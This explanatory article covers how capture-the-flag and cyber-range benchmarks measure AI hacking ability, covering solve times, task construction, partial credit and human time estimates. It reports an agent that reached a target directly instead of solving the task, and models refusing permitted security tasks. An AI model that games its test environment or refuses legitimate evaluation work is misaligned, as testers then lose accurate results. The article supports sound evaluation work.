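# Time-to-solve benchmarks for AI cyber capabilities: how they are designed and what their results mean

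## What is a capture-the-flag test, and what can be timed in it?

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a computer-security puzzle whose answer is a secret string of text, the flag. The task's designer takes a program, a website, an encrypted message or a copy of a disk, leaves a weakness in it, and places the flag where only someone who finds that weakness can read it. A computer scores the task by comparing the solver's answer with the flag. This takes no judgement and little effort, which is a large part of why CTF tasks appeal to people who test AI systems.

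The hacking conference DEF CON held the first widely known capture-the-flag contest for humans in 1996. In the most common format, teams pick from a board of independent tasks and collect points for each flag. Universities and companies use the contests for training and recruitment, according to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026), a University of Warwick study.

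Organisers usually sort the tasks into five categories. In reverse engineering, the solver gets a program as machine instructions, without its source code, and has to work out what it does. Web tasks put the flag behind a website with a security flaw. Cryptography tasks involve a poorly chosen or misused cipher. In binary exploitation, which players call pwn, the solver gives a running program input that makes it misbehave. In forensics, the solver looks for something hidden in traces such as a disk image or a recording of network traffic. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024), a collection of 40 contest tasks for testing AI, adds a sixth category for everything else.

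Early language models' success depended a good deal on the category of challenge. Cryptography puzzles consist mostly of text and code, which a model can read, and Macaulay and colleagues report that models solved these first. A compiled program can't usefully be read as text, and binary exploitation requires a debugger, which early models could not operate. Programmers later overcame both obstacles by connecting models to tools.

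### How an AI agent works on a task

A language model by itself can only read and write text. To open a file or run a program, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model the task, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The model and scaffold together are called an agent.

The scaffold first sends the model a description of the task and a list of files. The model replies with a command, such as one that prints all the readable text inside a program. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated computer, often one with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. The scaffold then adds the output to a running record, which the model reads before writing its next command. This continues until the model submits the flag, gives up or hits a limit.

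An attempt is one such run, from a fresh start to its end. Testers make several attempts at each task because the same agent can solve it once and fail the next time. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, makes six per task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made ten for most of the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

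Results depend on the whole agent, and changing the scaffold can change them substantially. When AISI reworked the instructions and tools around one leading model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, saw a similar effect when it entered Claude in human contests in 2025. At PicoCTF, an event for high-school students, Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher typed the challenges into a chat window by hand, and far more quickly once it could use Kali Linux.

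Models read and write in tokens, fragments of text about the size of a word or part of one. Testers cap the number of tokens an agent may use in one attempt, and this token budget runs down quickly because the model typically rereads the record in every round. Suppose each round adds 5,000 tokens to the record and everything the model reads counts toward the budget. The first round uses 5,000 tokens, the second 10,000 and the twentieth 100,000. Together, the twenty rounds use 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050,000 tokens, although the finished record is only 100,000 tokens long. Testers can also leave the rereading out of the count. AISI's *Setting Limits* describes a setting in Inspect, its software for running such tests, that counts only the tokens the model writes.

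Agents have been allowed more work per task as models have improved. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues gave their agent 15 rounds per task and a memory of the last three exchanges. By 2026 AISI was allowing 2.5 million tokens for a self-contained task and up to 100 million for an attack on a simulated network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the 2.5 million limit as relatively low.

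### The quantities that go by the name of time

AI solve time is the clock time from the start of a successful attempt to the moment the agent submits the flag. METR does not publish it because it says the figure varies greatly with the company serving the model and the exact setup of the agent. An agent on a busy server, for example, spends part of its time in a queue. Inspect therefore records both total time and "working time", which excludes time the agent spends waiting for a connection to the model, retrying a failed request, or waiting for a person to approve an action. AISI points out that working time may come out too low, because background processes can keep running while the clock is stopped.

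Running copies of an agent in parallel also makes solve times harder to interpret. Macaulay and colleagues built an agent that started a separate solver for every challenge in a beginners' university contest, and it solved twenty of them in under ten minutes. Any one of the solvers may have needed most of that time, so it would be a mistake to divide the total and report thirty seconds per challenge.

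Results also depend on when the clock starts. At a contest that the training company HackTheBox held for people and AI agents, Anthropic's researcher launched Claude 32 minutes late, and it finished 30th of 161 teams and fourth of the eight AI teams. Anthropic then shifted the data as if Claude had started on time, and the same answers placed it 22nd overall and first among the AI teams.

A failed attempt has no solve time, so an average of solve times leaves out the challenges that were too hard. At an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first 60 minutes and only two more over the next two days. An average of its solve times would cover only those 15 challenges. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of a live contest, included failures by adding up each agent's time to first success on every challenge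 and counting the full time allowance wherever the agent failed. By this measure, the best agent reached second place on the human scoreboard in roughly four hours. Those hours are a sum over challenges taken one after another, so they are only loosely comparable with the human teams' hours on the contest clock.

Human task time is the time a skilled person needs for the task. Testers can hire experts and time them, or ask experts for an estimate. Many benchmarks mix the two. AISI, for example, timed people on over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest.

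First solve time is the time until the first team in a contest solved the task. In Cybench, it ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. It reflects the quickest of what may be thousands of teams, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical expert would need.

Reports also sometimes present limits on clock time or tokens as measurements, although the tester chose them beforehand. In Inspect, an attempt that reaches a limit still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect", so a tight limit makes some attempts fail that would have succeeded with more time or tokens. "Solved within an hour" may refer only to the time limit, not to how long the solve took.

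### One attempt, several figures

In an invented reverse-engineering task, the solver gets a small compiled program that asks for a licence key and prints the flag when the key is right. Contest organisers open the task at noon, and the quickest of 300 teams submits the flag at 13:10. A testing group later adopts the task, pays experts to solve it alone, and settles on 3 hours as the human task time. It then gives an AI agent one attempt, with limits of 60 minutes on the clock and 2 million tokens. The agent starts at 09:00 and submits the flag at 09:14. It has spent 5 of the 14 minutes waiting for a busy server and used 600,000 tokens.

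| Quantity | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI solve time, by the clock | 14 minutes | start and end of the attempt |
| AI solve time, without waiting | 9 minutes | the same attempt, less the queue |
| Human task time | 3 hours | experts working alone |
| First solve time | 70 minutes | the quickest contest team |
| Clock limit | 60 minutes | the testers' choice |
| Token budget | 2 million, of which 600,000 used | the testers' choice, and the meter |

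A journalist could accurately report that the AI solved a three-hour task or that it cracked the program in 14 minutes. Its speed advantage over people also depends on which times are compared. The agent was about 13 times faster than the hired experts (14 minutes against 180) and 5 times faster than the winning team (14 minutes against 70). Excluding the agent's waiting time, it was 20 times faster than the experts (9 minutes against 180).

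Suppose the group runs a second attempt and the agent doesn't solve the task within the 60-minute limit. That attempt is logged as a failure at 60 minutes and has no AI solve time. The human task time is still 3 hours and the first solve time is still 70 minutes, because both describe the task rather than the agent's attempt.

This stability makes human time a useful measure of difficulty, and "time-to-solve" in AI testing usually means human time. A "3 hours" label on a benchmark task describes how hard the task is. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the tasks in AISI's own collection. The 16 minutes are the experts' time, and Claude's own could be shorter or longer. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) makes the same point about its "time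 horizon", the human task time at which a model has a stated chance of success. The time horizon is not a measure of how long an AI can work alone, and AIs are usually much faster than people on the tasks they do solve.

Grading tasks by human time assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines, which is broadly true. In 2024, none of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested could solve, without hints, a task that had taken the first human team to solve it more than 11 minutes. But human time is a rough measure of difficulty for AI. AISI warns that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard.

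Fewer publications report how long the AI takes. *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on AI systems, compares human and agent solve times. For one challenge, which 212 of 768 human users solved, it lists 18.7 hours for people and 5.3 minutes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a ratio of about 210. It lists no time for any other model on that challenge, so the ratio describes only the one model that solved it. *CAI* (2025), which presents an open framework for building security agents, totals the times across many tasks and reports that the AI was 11 times as fast as human participants overall.

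Totals of that kind give more weight to longer tasks. For example, an agent might need 6 minutes for a task that takes people ten hours, and 10 minutes for each of twenty tasks that take people 5 minutes. The totals would be 700 minutes for people and 206 for the agent, so the agent would be 3.4 times faster overall despite being slower on twenty of the twenty-one tasks.

### Who runs the tests, and for which decisions

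Governments, AI developers, universities and security companies all run CTF tests. AISI, founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 advanced systems by late 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. In July 2026, NIST published the two institutes' joint study of a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Anthropic entered contests partly because the challenges were new, so Claude could not have seen the answers in its training data. Cybench came from Stanford University, while AIRTBench and CAI came from security companies.

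The results feed into decisions about releasing models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that many developers of the most advanced systems have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide which precautions a model needs. Governments use the same results to prepare. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses, and consulted it in building harder cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out a long chain of steps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these ranges in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do, not what the public could get from them. Test builders are struggling to keep up with the models. *AI's hacking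 skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) described the problem in July, as an August deadline for new American testing standards approached.

The kind of time that matters depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release mostly wants to know how hard a task it can complete, and human task time is a reasonable scale for that. A defender also has reason to care how long the agent takes. If an agent finishes a task in 14 minutes that takes an expert 3 hours, the defender has less time to notice an intruder and respond, however hard the task was. METR's published results don't provide the agent's running time, and the times in *AIRTBench* and *CAI* apply to the servers and scaffolds of early 2025.

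## How are capture-the-flag and reverse-engineering tasks built for testing AI?

A contest puzzle needs a good deal of preparation before testers can use it to compare AI systems. Human players bring their own tools and can message the organisers when something breaks, but an AI agent has only what the testers give it. The agent also attempts the task several times, so every attempt has to start from the same state. Zhang and colleagues documented this work task by task when they built Cybench in 2024. Cybench is still a good guide to how such tests are built, though as a test it is now mostly of historical interest. The best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, a post by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks.

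### Choosing the puzzles

Zhang and colleagues selected contests before selecting tasks. They rated professional-level contests on how many of the challenges still worked, how easy the challenges were to run, and how thorough the published solutions were, then chose four. They took 17 tasks from HackTheBox's 2024 contest, 12 from SekaiCTF, 9 from GlacierCTF, and 2 from HKCert, a government-run contest in Hong Kong. The smallest of these contests drew over 500 teams and the largest about 4,500.

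Cybench's tasks are spread unevenly across categories, with 16 in cryptography, 8 in web, 6 in reverse engineering, 4 in forensics, 2 in binary exploitation and 4 miscellaneous. The overall score therefore depends heavily on cryptography, and a single task changes the binary exploitation score by 50 percentage points.

Difficulty is much more evenly spread. Zhang and colleagues used first solve times to pick tasks ranging from very easy to very hard. The hardest took the first human team 747 times as long as the easiest. When the 40 tasks are ordered by solve time, each took on average about 18.5% longer than the one before it. A test with such a gradual increase can measure progress in both weak and strong models, at least until the strong ones solve the hardest tasks. The points set by contest organisers would have been a worse guide to difficulty, because organisers assign them by judgement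 before anyone has played.

In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI commissioned its first custom tasks before it adapted any public ones, because it expected to know better than a contest organiser which risks it wanted to model. It still found public tasks useful, because hundreds of people had already attempted them and left a record of how they did. AISI has had to get people to attempt its own tasks to create a similar record.

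### From puzzle to test

A Cybench task consists of a description of the goal, a set of starter files, and an evaluator, which is the program that checks the answer. The agent works inside a container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves like a separate computer. If the task has a live target, such as a website, the target runs in its own container, and the agent can reach it only over a network. Zhang and colleagues first put the agent and the target in the same environment, but separated them after an agent got into the target directly instead of solving the task.

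Starter files often include the target's own code for the agent to study. In that case, the agent's copy contains a dummy flag and the real one is only on the live target, so the agent doesn't get credit until its solution works there.

The package also has to keep working over time. Most programs rely on other programs, which their makers keep updating, so a task rebuilt from the same recipe a year later may behave differently or lose the weakness it was built around. To prevent this, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a test built on known bugs in a web browser, uses the version of every component from a particular date. Each package takes up about 80 gigabytes. Building such environments is slow. AISI complained that every new cyber test meant repeating the same setup and that others found the results hard to reproduce, so it wrote Inspect Cyber, an extension to its Inspect software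 that gives test builders a common format.

The Cybench prompt gives the model the goal, a list of files, the address of any target and the format of the answer. It also includes rules, such as running one command at a time and not answering until sure. Zhang and colleagues told the model that it was a security expert working on a challenge, because models given some earlier drafts of the prompt had refused the task on ethical grounds. Two Claude models still refused occasionally.

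Such rules can affect the score in ways that have little to do with security. In one version of the Cybench agent, every command had to end with a line break. GPT-4o left it out in one attempt and made no progress for eight rounds before it corrected the mistake. Lee and Brumley saw a larger effect when they added reminders during the attempt, such as to submit whatever the model had so far. With reminders, GPT-5.5 got at least halfway up their scale on 22 of 41 bugs instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, although part of its drop may come from connection failures, which became about three times as common and cut attempts short. Lee and Brumley therefore base their main comparison on attempts without reminders, in which every model gets the same prompt template and the same six tools.

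The evaluator in Cybench gives a score of 1 or 0. It searches both the submitted answer and the output of the agent's commands for the flag, so an agent whose commands print the flag passes even if it never submits the flag.

Finally, the builders have to confirm that the task can be solved. A broken task is easy to mistake for a very hard one, since every model fails both. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for each task that carries out the steps a computer can automate and prints the flag. Their system runs the script and checks the last line of its output against the correct answer. A separate program confirms that each live target is up and responding. AISI's adaptation of these tasks keeps this safeguard by letting testers run a task's solution version, if it has one, before they spend money on a model.

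A working script proves that the flag can be reached, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts the designer missed. Zhang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by inspecting the agents' attempts by hand.

### What a reverse-engineering flag measures

A reverse-engineering task typically consists of a single compiled program, perhaps with a file that the program produced. The program may contain the flag in disguised form, or the flag may be the one input that the program accepts.

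Reverse-engineering tasks are well suited to measurement. The solver usually has all the material from the start, so there is no need to explore a network or wait for a remote machine to respond. Every attempt begins with an identical file. The designer can also adjust the difficulty quite finely by making the program longer or its logic harder to follow, without changing anything else about the test.

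The verdict is clear because a flag is very hard to guess. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question succeeds a quarter of the time, while a flag of 16 random letters and digits has 62^16 possibilities, or about 5 × 10^28. Real flags are often readable phrases with a few letters swapped for digits, which makes them easier to guess, especially for a solver who already has half of one. A lucky guess at a whole flag is still so unlikely that testers can ignore it.

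A correct flag is weak evidence of how the solver found it. An agent may have reconstructed the whole program, understood only the few lines that mattered, remembered a published solution, or found a copy of the flag that the builders left behind by mistake. Each of these attempts scores 1. Someone who wants to know whether a model can reverse-engineer unfamiliar software has to read the record of the attempt to tell them apart.

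A failure is just as ambiguous. In two attempts at one Cybench task, GPT-4o found part of the flag, submitted it as the whole flag, and scored 0, the same score an agent that never opened the files would have received. A model may also fail because it refused the task. When AISI tested the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, it occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering. AISI repeated those attempts until the model complied. Counting the refusals as failures would have understated the model's skill.

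Ghanem describes how AISI learns more from each attempt than whether the agent passed or failed. Its staff read the agent's logs or have a second AI summarise where the agent got stuck, which helps when there are thousands of attempts. They may also divide the task into checkpoints beforehand.

### AISI's private suite

AISI's "narrow suite" is a collection of single-skill tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. It had 96 tasks in mid-2026, and the longest would take a human expert an estimated 12 hours. AISI uses a subset of 70 tasks for comparisons with older models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, sorts these 70 by the experience a person would typically need to solve them.

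| Tier | Typical solver | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | has a technical background but little security experience, like a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | has roughly 1 to 3 years' experience in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | has 3 to 10 years' experience | 19 |
| Expert | has more than 10 years' experience | 8 |

An average score can hide how a model did on the hardest tasks. A model that solved every task in the two lower tiers and nothing else would score 43 out of 70, or 61%. One that solved everything except the eight expert tasks would score 62 out of 70, or 89%, even though those eight are probably the ones a government worries about most. AISI also publishes results for each tier, which are more informative than the overall figure.

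Years of experience are a rougher measure than the first solve times in Cybench, which come from people solving the tasks. They also reflect how much expertise a task requires rather than how long it takes. A task that depends on one obscure piece of knowledge might take an expert only twenty minutes and still be too hard for a beginner, while another might take all day but be something a beginner could solve.

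AISI has also changed how it describes the tiers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it described apprentice level as less than one year of experience, but seven months later it gave a range of roughly one to three years. Before comparing apprentice-level results from the two publications, readers would need to check that the tasks are the same.

### Public tasks leak and private ones can't be checked

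Contest players often publish their solutions, so a language model's training data may include the solution to a task it is later tested on. This problem is known as training-data contamination. The model can then produce the flag, or at least the right approach, from memory. An agent with internet access can also look up the solution during the attempt. CAISI found several examples of solution contamination when it searched the logs of its own agent tests.

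Zhang and colleagues cite results from another collection, the NYU CTF Dataset, which consists of tasks from a university contest called CSAW. The dataset's makers reported that Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after the model's training data ended. This drop is what one would expect if Claude 3 had memorised the 2022 tasks, but it doesn't prove that, because the 2023 tasks may have been harder.

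Zhang and colleagues chose recent tasks for Cybench to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. Nearly half came out after December 2023, when the training data for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already ended. But a model trained in 2026 may have seen all 40 tasks, along with the solutions and the logs of earlier AI attempts, which the team also published. Irregular notes that some of the older scores in its chart of Cybench results had to be lowered because of contamination.

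The Cybench project page argues that publishing the code will do more to benefit security than to cause harm, and that other researchers can use it to assess risks in their own work. Publishing also lets outsiders run the tasks on new models, check the difficulty ratings and find faults that the builders missed. NIST found that its automated review of agents' logs spotted unintended shortcuts more reliably when it had the intended solutions for comparison. It suggests that test builders supply solutions in a standard format, but perhaps only on request, to keep them out of training data.

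AISI says it withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Irregular keeps its "Atomic Tasks", self-contained challenges that each test one basic skill, private because of contamination. It has experts design them to avoid any overlap with public collections, and it publishes only average results. When tasks are private, readers have to trust that they work, that a "hard" task is hard, and that a failure isn't caused by a flaw in the test. Testing a model that runs on its developer's computers also requires sending the task there, so the task stays private only if the developer handles it carefully.

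Some testers use both public and private tests, as in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that NIST published. For a newer set of tests called CyScenarioBench, Irregular published the method but kept the environments private, so outsiders can criticise the design but can't rerun the tests. Fresh private tasks seem to be better evidence of what the newest models can do, provided the tester has a record of careful work. A public benchmark is more useful for settling a disagreement between two testers, because both can run it and compare logs.

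### Partial credit

A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish a model that nearly solved a task from one that made no progress. In 2024, most Cybench tasks were too hard for any model to solve, so Zhang and colleagues divided every task into subtasks, which are questions about the steps leading to the flag. In one example with five subtasks, the first question is which file contains certain information. The last subtask in every task is to find the flag.

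The benchmark has three scores. Unguided performance is pass or fail on the task without the questions. In the guided version, the agent gets the questions one at a time, with five rounds of work and one answer for each. Subtask performance is the share of questions it answers correctly, and subtask-guided performance is whether it gets the flag at the end. In the five-question example, GPT-4o answered four correctly, including the last, which asks for the flag, so it scored 4/5 for subtask performance and 1 for subtask-guided performance.

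The models ranked differently on subtasks than on whole tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of the subtask questions correctly and GPT-4o only 28.7%, but GPT-4o solved slightly more tasks outright (12.5% against 10%). Zhang and colleagues traced much of the subtask gap to how often the models submitted an answer within the limit. GPT-4o did so for 49% of the questions and o1-preview for 78%. When they did answer, their accuracy was similar, at 58% for GPT-4o and 60% for o1-preview.

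Subtasks have other weaknesses as a measure. Their answers are often short and much easier to guess than a flag. The example task comes with eight files, so a random choice of file would be right one time in eight, and the required format can show how many characters the answer has. The questions also give away part of the solution, so the guided task differs from the one human teams faced, and their first solve time is a less accurate measure of its difficulty. An agent that finds the flag by another method may be unable to answer questions about the expected one.

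ExploitBench gives a different kind of partial credit, and the agent has to demonstrate each step to earn it. It uses 41 known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The agent receives a description of the bug and the official fix, so it doesn't have to find the bug, and the test measures how far it can exploit it. Lee and Brumley define 16 milestones, which they also call flags, although these are not secret strings. The milestones form five levels. At the first, the agent has to make V8 run the faulty code. At the second, it has to show that the fault has a visible effect, such as a crash. The third requires some control inside V8's protective boundary, and the fourth requires control beyond it. At the fifth, the agent can run any code it chooses.

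A program checks every milestone without human or AI judgement. For the upper three levels, it uses randomly changing values and requires the agent's submission to succeed in all three rounds, so the agent gets no credit for printing an expected answer or reusing a number from an earlier attempt. The drawback is that a submission that works in only two of the three rounds also gets no credit.

Lee and Brumley's results support the use of extra levels. In their main comparison, none of the eight publicly available models could run its own code through any of the 41 bugs, so a pass-or-fail test of that ability would have scored them all at zero. On the graded scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the third level on 16 bugs and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached it on none. A test that counted any visible effect as success would have made GPT-5.5 look fairly close to Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public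 at the time. GPT-5.5 produced a visible effect on 27 bugs and Mythos Preview on 37, but Mythos Preview reached the top level on 18 bugs and GPT-5.5 on none.

The scale has its own drawbacks. Its checks depend on the inner workings of V8, and Lee and Brumley concede that another engine would need new ones. They recommend a simpler pass-or-fail check for testing how many different programs an AI can break into at all. The levels also fit one family of V8 bugs poorly. These bugs rarely cause a crash, so a model that makes progress on one may earn little credit at the second level. And the headline result counts a milestone if the model reached it in any of three attempts, so it shows the most a model has managed, which may be well above its typical attempt.

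ExploitBench also has an unusual limit, ending each attempt after 300 turns, however long they take. A turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley argue that a limit on clock time penalises a model for its provider's slow servers. Their data support this, since models that reached the same level differed by a factor of about two in turns but by more than ten in clock time. Turns aren't a perfectly equal unit either. Some models write about three times as much per turn as others, so 300 turns allow them considerably more work.

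### Single tasks and cyber ranges

A single task tests one skill at a time, however detailed the scoring. Ghanem lists what CTF tasks usually leave out. Nearly all the tasks run on Linux, while company networks are full of Windows machines. They consist of a handful of containers that can all connect to one another, with few false trails and nobody watching for intruders. Real attacks also involve a lot of searching, which contest designers avoid because players would find it boring. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* gives a similar reason for moving from single tasks to longer scenarios: an operation against a well-secured target usually requires many different tasks in sequence.

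A cyber range is meant to test a full sequence of attack steps. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI counts the steps it completes, so an agent gets partial credit for an unfinished attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete all 32 steps.

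The steps take very different amounts of time. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its ranges, reports that the best attempt completed 22 of 32 steps (69%), but those steps accounted for only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours a human would need (43%). AISI's later posts put the total at 20 hours rather than 14, which shows how rough an estimate for such a long task can be.

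Ranges are closer to real attacks than single tasks are, but The Last Ones is still an easy target. It has no defenders or defensive software, and an agent isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. Its builders also deliberately included a path to the goal, whereas a real intruder can't be sure one exists.

When a model stalls partway through a long chain, AISI can't tell from its progress alone whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of its plan. A model that gets stuck early also never reaches the skills tested later. AISI built a second range, "Cooling Tower", around an attack on an industrial control system. In the April test, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computer sections, so the test gave very little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A separate task on industrial equipment would have tested that skill directly.

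Ranges are also hard to build. AISI runs complete virtual machines on its own servers because containers can't easily reproduce a mixed network, and Ghanem suspects that good ranges are scarce because the people able to build them are busy defending real systems. AISI had only two ranges in May 2026, so it left them out when it estimated how long a task models can complete. It relied instead on the narrow suite, where it has a human time for every task.

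## How is the human time for a task established?

Every task in AISI's narrow suite has a human time, but AISI timed people on only some of the tasks. Other test builders take their times from contest scoreboards, specialists' opinions or a language model's guesses, and a label of "3 hours" looks the same whichever source it came from. Testers use these labels to report what a model can do, so any error in the labels carries over to the result. If every label were half the correct length, a model that can handle four-hour tasks would get credit for only two-hour ones.

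### The fastest team

First solve time is easy to collect because the contest's server has already recorded it. It also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so Zhang and colleagues describe Cybench's difficulty ratings as objective. But the first team to finish is usually much faster than a typical expert.

In the invented contest below, ten security professionals each enter as a one-person team. The table shows how many minutes each team spent on each of two tasks. A dash means the team gave up.

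| Team | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 40 | 75 | 90 | 110 | 150 | 170 | 200 | 260 | 330 | 480 |
| Task B | 100 | 140 | 180 | 240 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

If everyone starts task A when it opens, its first solve time is 40 minutes. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth times, is 160 minutes, so the typical professional took four times as long as the first solver.

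The first solve time also depends on the size of the contest. If only five of the ten teams had entered, picked at random, there would have been an even chance that team 1 was absent. In that case, the first solve time would have been at least 75 minutes for the same task. Cybench draws on contests of very different sizes, so its times aren't fully comparable. Real teams also tend to have several members. If five people solve a task together in 40 minutes, the scoreboard shows 40 minutes, though they may have put in 200 minutes of work between them.

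Other errors make first solve times too long. The contest clock starts when the organisers release a task, even if a team is busy with something else. Peters (2025), who used Cybench's first solve times in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, notes that teams may work on problems in parallel or one after another. If team 1 had spent the first 90 minutes on other tasks, it would have solved task A at 130 minutes, and team 2's 75 minutes would have become the first solve time. Cybench's longest first solve time, almost 25 hours, may well include other challenges, meals and sleep. The first solve time probably understates expert effort for most tasks in a large contest, but for the very longest ones it could be too short or too long.

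### The typical strong team

Using the median of many teams avoids relying on a single exceptional one. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI's hacking abilities, took this approach with data from Cyber Apocalypse, a Hack The Box contest in March 2025 with 62 challenges and 8,129 registered teams. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) uses the organiser's method of timing players. The clock starts when a participant first downloads the files or starts up the target, and stops when the participant submits the flag. This excludes time spent on other challenges beforehand, but the recorded time is still too long for someone who downloads every file at the outset or sleeps partway through a challenge.

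Testers then have to decide whose times to include. Anyone could enter Cyber Apocalypse, and the players ranged from casual to professional. Taking the median time of everyone who solved a task can make a hard task look easy, as task B in the table shows. Only the four strongest teams solved it, and their median is 160 minutes, the same as the median for task A, which everyone solved. Comparing the same four teams on both tasks is more sensible. Their median for task A is 82.5 minutes, so task B took them about twice as long.

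Petrov and Volkov used a team's place on the scoreboard as a measure of its expertise and tried several cut-offs. The results changed with the cut-off but stayed within a similar order of magnitude. They conclude that AI can solve challenges that take a median participant about an hour. The graph behind this conclusion uses the top 1% of teams and shows 1.3 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. An ordinary participant would presumably need longer on the same challenges.

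The best contest teams may also be faster than equally skilled people who don't compete. At an earlier contest that Palisade ran with Hack The Box, a few human teams kept up with the AI agents. They attributed their speed to long experience as professional players and familiarity with the standard techniques for such puzzles. A security consultant who rarely enters contests might know just as much about real systems and still take longer.

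### Timing hired experts

Paying people to do the task under known conditions gives testers much more control. METR contracts people to attempt most of its tasks, generally with the same instructions and resources as the AI agents, and asks them to work quickly. It then calculates the geometric mean of the successful times by multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. A few very slow people raise this less than they would raise an ordinary average. For task A, the geometric mean is about 151 minutes and the ordinary average is about 190.

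Estimating human time from successful attempts alone makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. For example, five experts might each get up to eight hours, with two finishing in four and six hours and three running out of time. The geometric mean of the successful times is 4.9 hours, even though most of the experts needed more than eight.

The choice of participants can also make the measured human time longer. According to *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting human times, METR's participants knew the relevant field but had not seen the task before. An employee who already knew the software might finish much sooner. Such familiarity matters less for CTF tasks, which are new to every player.

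When only a few people attempt each task, the result depends heavily on who happens to be timed. A tester who timed only one of the ten professionals in the table on task A could have recorded anything from 40 minutes to 8 hours. AISI acknowledges that other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones it timed.

More timings would help, but longer tasks require more expert time. Timing five experts takes a total of 100 minutes for a 20-minute task and 60 hours for a 12-hour task. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks, but it has only a few timings for the six longest, which take eight hours or more. Those six tasks would best distinguish the strongest models from one another.

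### Asking experts for an estimate

For the rest of its suite, AISI uses experts' estimates of how long each task would take. Getting an estimate takes minutes, even for a task that would take days, but AISI says its estimates could be too high or too low.

In a check outside cybersecurity, experts overestimated on average how long tasks would take. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tests AI on office work in banking, consulting and law, and experts estimated the time each task would need. Other experts then did 96 of the tasks from scratch. The paper reports an average estimate of 1.70 hours and an average actual time of 1.37 hours. It gives the overestimate as 0.45 hours, or 33%, but its own averages differ by 0.33 hours, or 24%.

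An error of that size would matter little for most purposes, but security tasks may be harder to estimate. People spend much of their time on a CTF task trying ideas that don't work, and an estimator who has read the solution can easily forget to count that time, which would make the estimate too low. Very long tasks are even harder to estimate, as AISI's revised estimate for the cyber range The Last Ones suggests.

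### Estimates made with AI help

Peters needed human times for five collections of tasks, which ranged from typing a single command to solving day-long contest problems. Only Cybench came with recorded human times. For a collection of command-line exercises, he estimated some times by hand, asked Claude Opus 4 to estimate more, reviewed its answers, and repeated the process until every task had a time. He did much the same for tasks from a high-school contest and a university contest, using Cybench tasks as reference points.

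This method can spread an error from one collection to another. If task A from the table were a reference point, it would be labelled with its first solve time of 40 minutes, although a typical professional needs 160. If a model correctly estimated that another task takes twice as long, it would label that task 80 minutes, when a typical professional would need 320. A reader pointed out to Peters that first solve times come from the fastest team. He agreed, and said this could be a significant reason why his results for AI were so much lower than METR's results for software tasks.

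Peters also acknowledges that he is a software engineer, not a security professional, and that he relied more on AI as the tasks became longer and more complex. He had hoped to collect submission times from old contest websites, but most of the pages were missing or inaccessible, and the people behind the task collections didn't reply. A language model's estimate may also reflect how hard the task looks to the model, which is a problem when comparing models with people.

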